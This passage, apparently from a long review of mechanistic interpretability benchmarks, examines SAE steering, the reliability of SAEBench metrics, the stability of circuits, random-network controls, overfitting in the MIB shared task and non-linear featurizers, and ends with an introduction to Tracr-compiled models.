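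With the reservations above about how they did it, these papers raise SAEs' steering performance from far below LoRA's to roughly the same level, but none raises it above prompting's. The conclusion from AxBench that SAEs are bad at steering was therefore too strong, because it depended on which latents and labels the benchmark used. The narrower conclusion that prompting steers better than SAEs has held up so far.

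### When is a changing ranking a fault?

It is reasonable for a ranking to change with the settings if different people have good reasons to want each setting. CPR and CMD measure different things about a circuit. Detection and steering are different tasks, and someone monitoring a model for signs of deception may not care that a probe steers badly. In these cases, a single combined ranking would hide differences that users need to know about.

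The same reasoning applies to prompting as a baseline. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the comparison can seem unfair, since developers train language models to follow instructions, while steering with latents does "controlled damage" to the model. Prompting should still be included when the goal is just to get a poem about baseball, whether or not that is fair to steering. But if someone wants to check whether a latent really represents baseball, steering is a causal test of that claim, and how well prompting works is irrelevant.

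Other changes have no such justification. Nobody studying the IOI circuit has a reason to prefer averaging the percentages over calculating one percentage from the averages, or to prefer seven sentences per template over a hundred. If a circuit looks good under one choice and bad under the other, the score reflects the procedure rather than the circuit. The same problem arises when a method's score on selected concepts is compared with its rivals' scores on all of them.

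The type of ablation can belong to either group. Miller and colleagues explain that replacing activations with zeros tests for a circuit that includes the decision to write a name at all, while replacing them with averages tests only the choice between names. Both are reasonable to study, but the choice of ablation becomes a fault when a paper reports a faithfulness score without saying which of the two it tested, or when a benchmark uses one ablation to find the circuit and the other to define the correct circuit it is compared with.

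Benchmark builders could separate these cases by publishing the ranking under several defensible settings. MIB's leaderboard partly does this, with separate tabs for CPR and CMD and averages that update when a user selects particular models or tasks. But users can't change the type of ablation or how size is counted, so they can't check whether a method's lead depends on either choice.

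## Can the scores tell a better method from chance?

Rankings can change with the metric or the type of ablation, but scores also vary by chance. Most depend on random choices, such as which examples are used to train a probe, which latents a language model describes and which sentences a circuit method is run on. If one method's lead over another is smaller than the variation caused by these choices alone, it isn't evidence that the method is better.

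A benchmark can give the same score every time without measuring what it should, just as a stuck thermometer always gives the same reading. To find out whether a high score reflects something a model learned, researchers also apply the method where nothing has been learned, such as to a network with random weights, and check whether the score falls. Some SAEBench metrics pass either the repeatability check or this one but do badly on the other.

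### How much a score moves by itself

Suppose a score averages 0.20 and its standard deviation from run to run, s, is 5% of that, or 0.01. A researcher scores two SAEs once each. Both scores contain some error, so their difference has a standard deviation of √2 × s. If the SAEs are equally good, the difference will stay within

1.96 × √2 × s ≈ 2.77 × s ≈ 0.028

in 95% of cases. A lead of 0.02 could therefore easily be luck.

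This formula assumes that the researcher knows s exactly. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, estimated s from only five runs, so his estimates could be too low. He therefore replaces 1.96 with 2.78, the value from Student's t distribution for five runs, which raises the threshold to 3.93 × s, or 0.039 in the example. Averaging several runs of each SAE lowers the threshold to about 2.3 × s with three runs and 1.5 × s with five, by Chanin's formula (he gives 1.6 and 1.0, but those figures omit the √2).

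Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, audited six of its evaluations. One of them, sae-probes, is a later addition that runs sparse probing on 113 datasets instead of five and tunes each probe more carefully. In the first test, he ran each evaluation five times, with different random seeds, on one published SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 latents. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation, s, as a percentage of the mean.

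| Metric | Mean score | Coefficient of variation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.3% | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause | 0.676 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
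| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents deleted | 0.345 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

SCR, which tests whether deleting latents removes a misleading cue, varied by 3 to 6% across its settings. TPP, which tests whether deleting latents harms one probe without harming the others, varied by 16 to 39% when it deleted 50 latents or fewer. At TPP's usual setting of ten deletions, the mean score was 0.025, below the threshold of about 0.039, so a single run couldn't reliably show that this SAE did better than one that scored zero.

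The percentages exaggerate the differences in noise between metrics. In absolute terms, TPP with ten deletions is about as noisy as sparse probing with one latent (0.010 against 0.009). TPP looks far noisier in percentage terms because its scores start near zero, while a probe that guesses already gets 50%. RAVEL's disentanglement score is steady partly because it averages two other scores, one for changing the intended attribute and one for leaving the rest alone. Each of these varies by nearly 3%, but evidently in opposite directions, so the average hardly changes.

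The thresholds don't carry over well from one SAE to another. For SCR with 500 deletions, s was 0.007 on an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.060 on one for GPT-2. Anyone who needs a precise threshold has to repeat the runs on the SAE in question.

### Better SAEs with worse scores

In his second test, Chanin checked whether a score improves as an SAE trains. He trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, each on 1.5 billion tokens (pieces of text), and scored 28 snapshots of each SAE. Most metrics rose during training, but TPP fell for all four SAEs whenever it was calculated by deleting 50 or more latents, and SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even at its usual setting of ten latents.

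A score that falls with longer training doesn't prove that the metric is faulty. The training might spread a concept over more latents and make it harder to delete, in which case the lower score would be accurate. Chanin's third test helps because it uses SAEs whose quality he could calculate. He trained 35 SAEs of five designs on artificial activations. Each activation was the sum of a few of 16,384 known directions, so he could measure how closely the SAEs' latents matched the true directions. He then computed the rank correlation between this match and each metric's scores. The correlation is 1 if both put the SAEs in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

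For sparse probing, the correlation between score and SAE quality lay between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks involving features the SAEs had room to learn. For TPP at its usual setting, it was −0.03. For SCR, it was 0.65 with ten deletions but −0.64 with 500, where better SAEs tended to score worse. Even with ten deletions, an SAE that Chanin built directly from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones, which is hard to explain as a real fault in that SAE.

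Chanin also repeated the test on three variations of the artificial data, and SCR's correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. He takes this as a sign that the metric is fragile, but he trained only five SAEs per variation, and a rank correlation among five items can change a lot by chance. Sparse probing with 16 latents had little room left to register improvement, because almost every SAE exceeded 99% accuracy on single features. The SAEs could still improve a lot, since their match to the truth ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79.

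The table gives Chanin's verdicts. Its second column shows the ratio of the differences between the four SAEs from the training test to the fluctuations between snapshots of the same SAE. When the ratio is about 1, choosing a winner from one snapshot is roughly a matter of chance.

| Metric | Separation of SAEs | Match with known truth | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction measures | 8–14 | Not reported | Use |
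| sae-probes | 5–7 | Not tested | Use; the most reliable of the six evaluations |
| Sparse probing | 1.8–4.2 | Good, but saturates | Use |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 2.6 | Not testable on artificial data | Use |
| Automated interpretability | 1.8 | Not testable on artificial data | Use |
| RAVEL, cause and isolation | 0.7–1.0 | Not testable on artificial data | Avoid |
| SCR | 1.5–3.9 | Changes sign with the setting | Avoid |
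| TPP | 1.1–3.9 | None at the usual setting | Avoid |

SCR often separates SAEs better than automated interpretability does. Chanin rejects SCR because it can rank SAEs in the wrong order, which is worse than failing to rank them. His verdicts on SCR and TPP weaken the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since these are two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs led. He didn't audit absorption, another of the five, because it measures one specific fault.

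Developers usually compare SAEs that are much more similar than the four in the training test, so Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed in one setting, each from three random seeds. Of 34 scores, only seven separated the variants by more than chance, and four of those were reconstruction measures. On nine others, including SCR and TPP at their usual settings, each seed produced a different winner. A developer who trained each variant once and then repeated the training would probably have found a different best variant the second time.

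### Different circuits with similar scores

For circuit methods, much of the randomness comes from the choice of example sentences. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how this choice affects attribution patching and its variants, the family that did best in MIB. They tested GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: IOI, matching a verb to a singular or plural noun, and completing a date with a later year than the one in the prompt.

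When GPT-2's edges were patched one at a time, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across sentences was often about half the mean. When the effects were estimated with attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise to an effect that already varies.

They then drew 100 new datasets from the original examples by bootstrap resampling. This means picking examples at random, and putting each one back after picking it, until the new dataset is as large as the old. Some examples appear several times, and in a large dataset about 37% don't appear at all. Méloux and colleagues searched for a circuit in each dataset and compared the circuits in pairs using the Jaccard index:

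J = (edges in both circuits) / (edges in either circuit)

If two circuits have 20 edges each and share 14 of them, their Jaccard index, J, is 14/26, or 0.54. With bootstrap resampling, J averaged 0.561 over all models and tasks. It rose to 0.790 with newly generated datasets and to 0.799 with paraphrased prompts, which were tested on only two of the tasks. Bootstrapping may lower J more because it leaves fewer distinct examples, in which case larger datasets would help. Circuits in the Llama models varied more than those in GPT-2.

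The method's settings also affected which circuit it found. For the year task in the instruction-trained Llama model, two versions of the same method found circuits of 10 and 28 edges, with a Jaccard index of 0.086, which implies three shared edges. The two circuits disagreed with the full model on almost the same share of inputs, 20% and 19%. A benchmark that tests only a circuit's behaviour, as MIB does for ordinary models, would therefore give them similar scores even though they offer different explanations.

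These circuits were very small, and some were poor. On IOI, the same model's circuits disagreed with the model on about 70% of inputs or more, and better circuits might overlap more. The Jaccard index also counts every edge equally, so the most important edges could be stable even if the others change. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this last point and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index over at least 100 bootstrap samples exceeds 0.8. Resampling can also improve a method. Nikankin and colleagues used it to choose edges, and their shared-task entry did especially well on CMD.

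### What a random network scores

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. Because the analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, some places passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an equivalent in BERT, an older language model. The model had random weights instead of learned ones, and its input was 300 sentences from film reviews. Several directions in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. A standard correction would remove most of these correlations, as it would for the salmon.

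A probe predicted sentiment better than chance from the activations of a BERT with random weights. Such a network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews. Beating chance therefore doesn't show that training taught BERT anything about sentiment. To show that, the probe has to do better on the trained network than on random ones.

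The paper proposes testing this directly. The researcher applies the same method to B randomised copies of the network and counts how many score at least as high as the trained one. If the count is m, then

p = (m + 1) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 randomised copies matches the trained network's score, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Other controls test narrower questions. Randomising a single block of the network tests whether that block matters, and comparison with a partly trained copy shows what the rest of training added. The 2018 weight randomisation test for saliency maps used the same logic but compared the maps themselves instead of their scores.

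Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of control to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they used the trained version, the version before any training, and two versions with random weights matched in scale to the learned ones. One of these two kept the trained word embeddings (the vectors that represent individual words). A further control kept the trained weights but gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared, which destroyed any consistent link between words and activations.

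A language model described 100 latents sampled from each SAE. The scores measured how well another call to the model could use each description to tell which marked words activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the control stayed near chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smaller models.

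The latents themselves were different. In the random networks, they typically responded to a single word, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small". A latent like that is very easy to describe, so it scores well. The average description score therefore didn't show the difference, but Heap and colleagues found it with a fairly simple second measure, entropy, which is low if a latent's activity is concentrated on one word and high if it is spread over many. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts, but not in those of the random networks.

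The usual defence of SAEs is that the random network does contain something to find. Text has a sparse structure of its own, since any one passage involves only a few of the many possible concepts. Suppose an input vector is x = Dz, where z is a long list of concepts, mostly zeros, and the columns of D are their directions. A layer with random weights W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z

The concepts have new directions, but z is the same sparse list, and an SAE can recover it. Real networks also have non-linear steps. In small experiments by Heap and colleagues, the sparse structure seemed to remain after those steps too, and random networks sometimes made their inputs look even sparser.

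If this is right, the SAE is describing real structure in the text, and it is a mistake to credit that structure to the model's training. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs may capture much more in trained networks, and they leave the cause of the high scores open. They also discuss an earlier study of chess models in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Useful chess concepts aren't necessarily rare in the way that words are, so a random network's activations may retain less structure from the input for an SAE to find. How hard it is to outscore a random network therefore depends on the data as well as the metric.

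### Random dictionaries

Another control keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with three restricted versions. The first keeps the decoder's directions at their random starting values. The second does the same for the encoder's directions, so training can adjust only the decoder and the thresholds at which latents fire. The third, called "soft-frozen", lets the decoder learn but keeps each of its directions at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start (1 means the same direction and 0 a perpendicular one).

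| Metric | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Automated interpretability (BatchTopK) | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | About 30% of latents above 0.7 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| RAVEL (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

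Korznikov and colleagues conclude that because their baselines match fully trained SAEs, current metrics can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. Most of the near-ties involve the soft-frozen version, which isn't very random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to some useful direction perpendicular to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder therefore has a lot of room to learn, and its encoder is unrestricted.

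The fully frozen versions are better controls, and they did clearly worse on reconstruction and RAVEL. In sparse probing, the frozen decoder tied with the trained SAE, and the frozen encoder trailed by 0.05. That gap is somewhat larger than the 0.035 that Chanin gives as the smallest reliable difference for one latent, though his figure comes from another SAE. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a large dictionary is enough to produce high probing scores. With more than 70,000 latents, some will correlate with a concept by chance, and the test selects those.

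Their evidence about reconstruction is stronger. Four SAE designs each reconstructed about 71% of the variance in artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Reconstruction separates SAEs better than any other measure in Chanin's audit and has very little noise, but a good score doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features.

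Chanin also tried two more drastic controls on a published SAE with about 16,000 latents. One had a random encoder and decoder, with its threshold set so that the usual number of latents fired. The other kept the trained encoder but shuffled the decoder's directions among the latents.

| SAE | Sparse probing, 5 latents | sae-probes, 5 latents | Automated interpretability | RAVEL | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
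| Trained | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 | 0.046 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| Random | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

Every metric scores the random SAE below the trained one, but the random SAE's probing accuracy of 0.744 would look respectable to someone who didn't know it was random. The trained SAE's 0.858 closes only 45% of the gap between that score and a perfect one. Automated interpretability and both kinds of probing use only the encoder, so shuffling the decoder didn't change their scores. Those scores therefore can't support a claim about the decoder directions an SAE has learned, which are what researchers use for steering.

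SCR and TPP fell almost to zero for both damaged SAEs, as they should, yet these are the metrics Chanin advises against. They can be used to distinguish a trained SAE from a useless one, but they are unreliable for choosing between two trained SAEs, which is what developers mostly use a benchmark for.

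## What happens when methods are built to raise the score?

Nobody tried to make Chanin's random SAE score well, but people who submit methods to a leaderboard do try to raise their scores. Mueller and colleagues intend MIB's two leaderboards to encourage progress as well as record it. This exposes the leaderboards to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people work to raise it.

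A method's score on an interpretability benchmark can go up for three reasons:

- The method explains the model better. For example, it finds connections that the model relies on and earlier methods missed.
- The method fits the test items. Its developers adjust it until it does well on the particular sentences in the test, but it does no better on other sentences.
- The method fits the metric. It gains from some quirk of the scoring rule, whatever the sentences are. Blurring a saliency map does this under ROAR, since the blur adds no information about the model but nearly always improves the score.

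A private test set keeps developers from fitting a method to the test sentences, which they never see. They can still fit it to the metric, because the organisers score the private sentences by the same rule as the public ones. Blurring a saliency map, for example, would raise its score as much on hidden photographs as on public ones.

It also does not guard against gains that hold only for MIB's own tasks. Mueller and colleagues included two little-studied tasks with this risk in mind, but developers can now optimize for those too.

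### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP is a series of workshops on interpreting language models. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019), a report on the first workshop, noted that researchers had no agreed way to evaluate their methods, and called for shared tasks. The eighth workshop, held in Suzhou in November 2025, included a shared task based on MIB. Arad and colleagues published the findings.

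Three teams entered the circuit track with eight methods, and one team entered the causal variable track with two. The teams were not fully independent of each other or of MIB. Eight of the nine people on the causal variable team were also on one of the circuit teams, and four of the seven members of another circuit team had helped build MIB.

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines existing methods, on the theory that each is biased towards different parts of a model. The team's best entry, the hybrid ensemble, averages the importance scores that four methods give to each edge. Three are versions of attribution patching. The fourth, edge pruning, learns which edges to keep, starting from the scores of one of the other three.

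Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in another report titled *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the usual scores but changed how a circuit is built from them. An edge with a positive score helps the model towards the right answer, and one with a negative score pushes it away. For IOI in GPT-2, 9.1% of edges had a positive score on some samples of the data and a negative score on others. The team made three changes:

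1. They recalculated the scores on ten resampled datasets and dropped edges whose sign was uncertain.
2. They reserved a minimum share of the circuit for edges with positive scores.
3. They replaced the usual step-by-step selection of edges with integer linear programming, which searches for the connected circuit with the highest total score.

Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from the model's input to its output instead of single edges.

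The organisers required entries for only three pairs of model and task. The table compares the entries' scores on the private test sets with those of attribution patching with integrated gradients over the inputs, the method that did best in MIB. Lower CMD (distance from the full model's behaviour) and higher CPR are better.

| Method | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 | CMD: IOI, Qwen-2.5 | CMD: MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | CPR: IOI, GPT-2 | CPR: IOI, Qwen-2.5 | CPR: MCQA, Qwen-2.5 |
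|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients (baseline) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Edge selection (Nikankin and colleagues) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
| Path scoring (Brunello and colleagues) | 0.02 | 0.57 | – | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

These results look less favourable to the entries than the published findings do. Arad and colleagues describe their tables as private-set results, but their baseline figures match those Mondorf and colleagues list for the public set. The baseline does better on the private set. For MCQA in Qwen-2.5, its CMD is 0.08 on the public set and 0.05 on the private one. The edge selection entry never beats the baseline's private scores on these three pairs.

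### Did the circuits explain more?

The hybrid ensemble improved on the baseline only in CPR, averaging 1.83 over the three pairs against the baseline's 1.59. Both average 0.03 on CMD. This matches how Mondorf and colleagues tuned the edge pruning. They searched for the settings with the lowest CMD − CPR on the validation data. Because CMD was already close to zero, most of the possible improvement in this formula came from raising CPR.

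The higher CPR means that the ensemble's circuits favour the right answer more strongly, which is useful for finding the parts of a model that help with the task. It isn't evidence that the circuits work more like the full model, and CMD, which would reflect a closer match, did not improve.

Nikankin and colleagues tested each of their changes separately on the validation data for six pairs of model and task. Dropping the edges with an uncertain sign improved CPR on all six pairs but worsened CMD on four. For IOI in Qwen-2.5, CMD rose from 0.03 to 0.28. They therefore recommended combining integer programming with the sign filter for CPR, and with a minimum share of positive edges for CMD, choosing that share separately for each pair. A user might well want a different method for each metric, but if uncertain edges were just noise, dropping them should not have made the circuits so much less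 like the full model.

The integer programming results show Goodhart's law on a smaller scale. The total score of a circuit's edges stands in for its faithfulness. In early experiments, integer programming found circuits with much higher totals than the usual selection did, but they were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues suspect that the edge scores don't match the edges' true importance. If so, a better search mainly finds circuits whose scores are too high.

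MIB includes one test, on a small model with a known circuit, that could have helped distinguish better explanations from better fits to the metric. Arad and colleagues list no entrant's score on that test.

### Where the headroom was

On five of MIB's eleven model-task pairs, the best baseline had a CMD of 0.03 or less before the shared task began. CMD can't go below zero, so even a perfect method could improve these scores by at most 0.03. Two of the three required pairs were among the five.

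There was more room for improvement on the multiple-choice tasks in Llama-3.1, where the best baselines scored 0.09 on MCQA, 0.11 on the easy ARC questions and 0.18 on the hard ones. Only the edge selection method attempted any of these, and it scored 0.45 on MCQA, far worse than the baseline. The entries were therefore concentrated on tasks with less room to show progress. Arad and colleagues mention limited memory and computing time as possible reasons for the gaps in their tables, and Nikankin and colleagues say that integer programming scales poorly to large models.

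Small gains are also hard to separate from differences in set-up. When Nikankin and colleagues ran the integrated gradients baseline on the public MCQA questions for Qwen-2.5, they got a CMD of 0.185, while Mueller and colleagues had reported 0.08. Their own recipe lowered it to 0.182. For IOI in Gemma-2, they got a baseline CPR of 5.62 instead of the reported 3.20. Mondorf and colleagues couldn't reproduce the baselines exactly either. Sample size can't explain a gap between two runs of one method on the same questions, even though the MCQA test sets have only 50 questions each.

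A CMD close to zero doesn't mean that circuit discovery is solved. MIB gives so little weight to small circuits that a method could raise the faithfulness of those with up to 1% of the edges from 0 to 1 and improve CMD by no more than about 0.015. Nikankin and colleagues report that reserving a share for positive edges especially helps smaller circuits, but improvements there can barely change CMD.

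### Gains from new featurizers

The causal variable track had larger gains. Hirlimann and colleagues extended distributed alignment search (DAS), the supervised method that had led the track. One of their two methods trains DAS with a small neural network attached:

h = GeLU(W_u·x)

x̂ = tanh(W_d·h)

Here x is the activation vector, W_u and W_d are learned weights, and GeLU and tanh are non-linear functions. The network can mix features in ways that no set of fixed directions can. The simpler method, which Arad and colleagues call "orthogonal", uses only the tanh step. These are the results for Llama-3.1, with the average percentage accuracy over layers first and the best layer in brackets:

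| Variable | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| RAVEL, country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| RAVEL, language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| MCQA, position | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
| MCQA, answer | 94 (100) | – | 95 (100) |
| Addition, carry | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |

Gains of 8 to 12 points on RAVEL are too large to dismiss as rounding or small changes in set-up. But Arad and colleagues warn that expressive featurizers might locate almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have. They ask for more controls to make sure a featurizer finds the variable in the model instead of learning it from the training examples.

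### How a featurizer can supply the variable

Their warning is based on a theorem that Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). If a featurizer can be any reversible function, then under certain assumptions every neural network appears to implement every algorithm for its task.

The carry variable shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's activation vector is different for every sum it reads. The vector then identifies the sum, even if the model never calculates a carry. A flexible enough featurizer can recognise the vector for 17+25, calculate the carry of 1, and store it in a separate feature. When the test replaces the 1 with a 0, the featurizer's reverse step can produce whatever activation vector makes the rest of the model answer 32. The submission then passes, even though the featurizer calculated the carry instead of the model.

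The theorem needs five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible answer.
4. The steps of the algorithm fit into the order of the network's layers, with some neurons left over.
5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

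Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for language models. They prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second assumption if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every word in their vocabulary.

The theorem shows only that a suitable featurizer exists, and training might never find it. Sutter and colleagues call the featurizer in their proof an extreme form of overfitting, because it depends on complete knowledge of the network and its activations. So they ran experiments to see what training finds.

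In the simplest experiment, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to answer yes if both pairs or neither pair matched, and no if only one did. With linear featurizers, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which would normally suggest that this layer no longer stored the comparisons in an accessible form. With non-linear featurizers, accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers, and it still exceeded 80% on a network with random weights.

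The next experiments used the IOI task and the Pythia language models. The proposed algorithm's one variable records whether the two names repeat in the same order or in reverse. The two smallest models (31 and 70 million parameters) never learn the task. But a non-linear featurizer reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on every model before the models were trained, when none of them could do the task.

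The largest model, with 410 million parameters, was also tested with featurizers of different sizes. The model begins to learn IOI after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer featurizer was nearly perfect throughout training, even before that point. Featurizers with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and a linear one came close only at the end, roughly following the model's own accuracy.

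In these experiments, a high score from a flexible featurizer gives little information about the model. But a flexible featurizer can still score poorly, as it did when Sutter and colleagues tested a third algorithm, in which one variable stores a copy of the first vector, on the small network. Accuracy stayed near 50%, which is what guessing gives on a yes-or-no question. The featurizer could match over 99% of its training examples when there were 1,000 of them, but no more than 55% when there were 1.28 million. It was probably too small to fit the function the theorem describes.

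It is hard to tell how far this applies to Hirlimann and colleagues' entries. Arad and colleagues write that the non-linear method uses its extra network only during training. If the featurizer that MIB scores is then an ordinary linear one, the theorem has less bearing on it. The two methods also scored almost the same on RAVEL, but the non-linear one should have gained more if the gains came from featurizers supplying the answers. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, and running both methods on an untrained copy of Llama-3.1 would be a better test.

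### Would a better carry score be genuine progress?

Mueller and colleagues hope that more complex featurizers will find the carry variable, and they write that beating their baselines on it "will require genuine progress". But a method might beat the baselines without such progress, because MIB accepts any reversible featurizer, including the kind that scored 100% on untrained models.

A featurizer could easily supply the carry, which depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. These digits have only a hundred combinations, and the training set has 34,400 addition examples. The featurizer would also have to change the model's answer by exactly ten, which is harder, but the results on untrained models suggest that training can achieve this sort of control.

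So far nobody has had to interpret a high carry score. The orthogonal method scored 65% at its best layer, the same as DAS, and Arad and colleagues list no result for the non-linear method on this task. If a later entry reaches 95%, it may be because Llama-3.1 stores the carry in a form that DAS couldn't find, or because the featurizer is calculating the carry itself. The second explanation would deserve serious attention, because there is evidence that language models add with heuristics instead of carrying.

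### Three safeguards and what they cost

One safeguard is to restrict featurizers, for example to linear ones. This would rule out the non-linear featurizers that scored 100% on untrained models. It might also have little downside at present. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use non-linear representations.

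But researchers who search only with linear tools will find only linear variables, so the lack of known non-linear ones is weak evidence against them. Researchers also disagree about what counts as non-linear. Language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle, which Sutter and colleagues cite as a non-linear representation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* treats the same finding as a linear feature with more than one dimension. Allowing only linear featurizers doesn't entirely remove the problem either. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear featurizers sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests they had learned part of the task themselves.

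A benchmark could report how the score rises with the size of the featurizer, instead of setting one size limit. For the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer featurizer was nearly perfect before training, while a single layer was enough late in training. The size needed to reach a given score therefore shows a difference between the untrained and trained model that the eight-layer score hides. But curves are harder to rank than single numbers, and nobody has a principled way to decide how much of a gain in accuracy justifies an extra layer. Researchers who used probes argued over the same question years earlier without settling it.

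A second safeguard is to train the same kind of featurizer on a copy of the model with random weights and compare the scores. MIB would have to change its rules to add this control, because it excludes any pair of inputs if the model gets either one wrong, which would leave almost no pairs for an untrained model. Subtracting the untrained score also wouldn't always give a sensible result, because the two smallest Pythia models scored lower after training than before and would get negative scores.

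Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for probes offer an alternative that keeps the trained model, which can still do arithmetic. Sutter and colleagues note that Arora and colleagues adapted these tasks to causal tests in 2024. For addition, one could randomly assign a 0 or 1 to each combination of last digits and train a featurizer to treat that value as the carry. If the featurizer did as well with this meaningless variable as with the real carry, a high carry score would mean little. This control roughly doubles the training needed for each entry.

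The third safeguard is to test on inputs of a new kind. Sutter and colleagues' featurizers did well on new IOI sentences, but their accuracy was low when those sentences also used names absent from the training data. An ordinary private test set, with new sentences but familiar names, would not have revealed the problem.

MIB's private IOI sentences contain new names and objects, so they should detect featurizers of this kind, but the shared task received no causal variable entries for IOI. For RAVEL, the equivalent would be a test on cities that don't appear in training. Addition is harder to test this way because there are no new digits. The organisers could withhold some combinations of last digits from training, such as 7 and 5, but that leaves fewer examples to learn from. A low score would then be ambiguous, because a featurizer that has found a real variable can also fail on new inputs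 if it had too few examples to locate the variable precisely.

Organisers could ask teams to submit such checks with their entries. In 2025 they asked for a featurizer, its inverse and the positions of the chosen features, but not for results on an untrained model or a meaningless variable. BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* page also limited each report to four pages, which left little space to describe such controls.

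## Can right answers be planted in models, and do the results carry over?

If researchers knew that Llama-3.1 adds numbers by carrying, they could tell whether a featurizer had found the carry in the model or calculated it itself. Nobody knows whether it does, but researchers can build other models in which they plant the answer. They can plant either a mechanism, which is how the model does its task, or a behaviour, which is what the model does. They can then score a method by how much of the planted answer it recovers. The score is useful only if methods that do well on these models also do well on ordinary ones.

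### Compiling a program into a model

The most direct way to know a model's mechanism is to write it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer without training.

The programs use a language called RASP, whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some operations change the value at each position in the text separately, as a feed-forward block does. Others choose which positions to read from and average their values, as an attention head does. One compiled model, which Miller and colleagues used in their study of faithfulness, computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. Its program has two lines:

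is_x = 1 if the character is x, otherwise 0

frac = average of is_x over all positions so far

For the text "xacx", the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1 and the second gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiler turns the first line into a feed-forward block and the second into an attention head. It also gives each variable its own dimensions in the activations. This model's activation vectors have 14 dimensions, of which 12 encode the input, one holds is_x and one holds frac. To test whether a method has found is_x, a researcher only has to check whether it points to the right dimension.

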